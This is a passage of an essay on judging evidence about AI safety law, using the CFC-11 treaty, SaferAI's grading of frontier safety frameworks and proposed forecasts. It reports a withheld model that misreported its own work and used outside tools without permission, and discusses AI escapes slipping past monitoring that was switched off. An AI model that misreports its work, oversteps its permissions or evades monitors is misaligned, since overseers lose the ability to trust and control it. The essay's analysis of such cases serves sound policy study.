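| Damage that grew gradually and that anyone could measure each year | Harm that would arrive in one event, with perhaps only near misses beforehand |
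| Instruments outside the industry that measured the cause directly | Records that the companies hold, and incident reports exempt from California's public records law |
| A model of the atmosphere that they could check against decades of data | No model of AI catastrophes, and no catastrophe to check one against |
| A treaty that cut the production of the harmful substance itself | Laws that mainly require plans and reports |

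The independent instruments still mattered after the treaty had succeeded. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions of the banned gas had risen by about 25 percent after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. From the official reports alone, compliance would have looked nearly perfect. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

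### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model could finish more difficult tasks on its own than earlier models, but did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the faults to reporters, and the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

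This looks like a risky release that somebody stopped, which is the kind of evidence that supporters of regulation need. It is evidence about the danger of AI, the company's standards and the law, but it is not equally strong on all three.

This case is evidence of danger, because a company is more likely to build a model like this if advanced AI is hard to control. It therefore counts against the view that models become better behaved as they become more capable. But neither fault is close to a catastrophe, and an ordinary quality check might also have stopped a model that misreports its own work, since that would annoy paying customers. Tests can also miss faulty models, and while the public hears about some of the models a company holds back, it seldom learns which released ones should have been held back. If OpenAI's tests catch 90 percent of models with such faults, it releases about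 one for every nine it stops, and if they catch half, it releases as many as it stops.

The case is better evidence about the company's standards. OpenAI gave up a launch while it was releasing models quickly. It released GPT-6 Astra and then two smaller models in September alone, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026). It had also delayed GPT-6 Astra over the summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described that delay as possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. Someone who believed that companies never put safety before speed should change their mind.

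It is less clear how long the standard will last. Both decisions came within three months of the Hugging Face attack, when a second failure would have been especially embarrassing. In November the company said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That sounds more like a delay than a cancellation, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

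The case provides almost no evidence about whether the law works, because OpenAI attributed the decision to its own tests and standards, not to a legal duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act, while its older Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own approach, which can go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. Some of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, such as misreporting its work, would not by themselves count as a catastrophic risk under California law.

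The law could still have had an influence that nobody mentioned. Executives may have worried about breaching a published framework, or about how a bad release would look to a court. Suppose a company would stop such a model 60 percent of the time with SB 53 in mind, and 50 percent of the time if it acted only on its own standards. Seeing the model stopped would then raise the odds that the law mattered by a factor of only 1.2. Internal records could be much better evidence. An email showing that executives changed their minds after lawyers warned that the release would break SB 53 would be strong evidence that the law mattered. Minutes of a meeting where nobody raised the law would be some evidence that it didn't.

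### Grading the paperwork

Since SB 53 works mainly through the frameworks that companies publish, evaluators have tried to measure how good these are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

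A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect how new the field is, but some of the gaps are basic. Every company scored below 25 percent on saying how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Some revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification.

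Even a high score would not show that a company was safe, since a written commitment may not match what the company does. Suppose one company's framework promises monitoring that would catch 90 percent of escapes, but staff switch it on for only half of the tests, so it catches 45 percent. A second company has a vague framework and ordinary monitoring that catches 70 percent, but it runs on every test. The second company would get a lower grade but have fewer escapes. The attack on Hugging Face resembled the first case, because OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that test. The CFC-11 reports also failed to match actual practice, on a larger scale.

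The grades do help identify which promises could count as evidence. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". A company can't break such a promise, so keeping it provides no evidence. Stelling and colleagues prefer paired thresholds, which require a model that reaches a set level on a test of dangerous abilities to have safeguards that reach a set level too. An outsider could check whether a company had followed such a rule. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53, which makes vague promises safer for companies than precise ones.

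The *International AI Safety Report* is cautious about whether any of this reduces risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says the world's risk management frameworks are "still immature" and have few quantitative benchmarks. Most of the measures remain voluntary.

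Some newer work comes closer to measuring risk itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that companies have structured safety documents before they continue a major training run. Each would be modeled on the "safety case" that aviation and nuclear engineers write, a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI. In November it began letting outside researchers assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of the four groups is METR, whose July investigation had not been allowed to cover how well the safeguards worked.

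Outsiders with that access could test precise claims. OpenAI says, for example, that its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. An assessor could give the instruction without warning and time the result. Either result would be informative, though a pass would show only that the system works once someone decides to use it.

### Writing predictions down first

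Most of this evidence will emerge over several years, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that by then people on both sides will misremember what they expected. Each side can guard against this by writing down now what it would expect to see in five years if it were wrong.

| View held today | What its holder might expect by the end of 2031 if the view is wrong |
|---|---|
| The rules are effective | Investigators with full access have searched for years without finding a serious attack that a legally required safeguard stopped, or a company that complied has caused a catastrophe |
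| The rules are unnecessary | Independent assessors have confirmed an attack that would probably have killed dozens of people if a legally required safeguard had been off |
| We have been lucky | Escapes have become rare although companies search for them just as hard, and outside teams paid to defeat the safeguards usually fail |

Models that anyone can download would provide a further test. Users can remove their safeguards, so releasing them comes close to having no rules, as it did with GPT-2's full release. If models as capable as today's best circulated freely for years without serious harm, the baseline risk from models of that strength would look low. Supporters of strict rules should say in advance that they would accept this conclusion, and sceptics should say what they would accept if serious harm followed.

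Such predictions are more useful when they include probabilities. Suppose a supporter gives a 60 percent chance that assessors will confirm a blocked attack of the kind in the table by the end of 2031, and a sceptic gives it 10 percent. If assessors do confirm one, the odds in favour of the supporter's view rise by a factor of six. If they don't, those odds fall by a factor of a little over two, because the supporter gave that outcome a 40 percent chance and the sceptic gave it 90 percent.

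A prediction that "incidents will fall" is nearly useless because the published counts are so unreliable. The two sides would have to agree on who decides whether an attack would have killed anyone, and on what happens if the law changes or companies stop admitting assessors. They would also need to name the kind of model they mean, since the models of 2031 will differ from those of 2026. Gartner did part of this for Y2K, so Quiggin could test its forecast while people were still arguing.

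The Illinois audits would be a good place to start. Before the auditors report, both supporters and sceptics could estimate how many serious gaps the auditors will find that companies had missed, and how many of those the companies will then close. If the auditors found almost nothing that the companies had not already fixed, that would support the sceptics' view, at least for audits.
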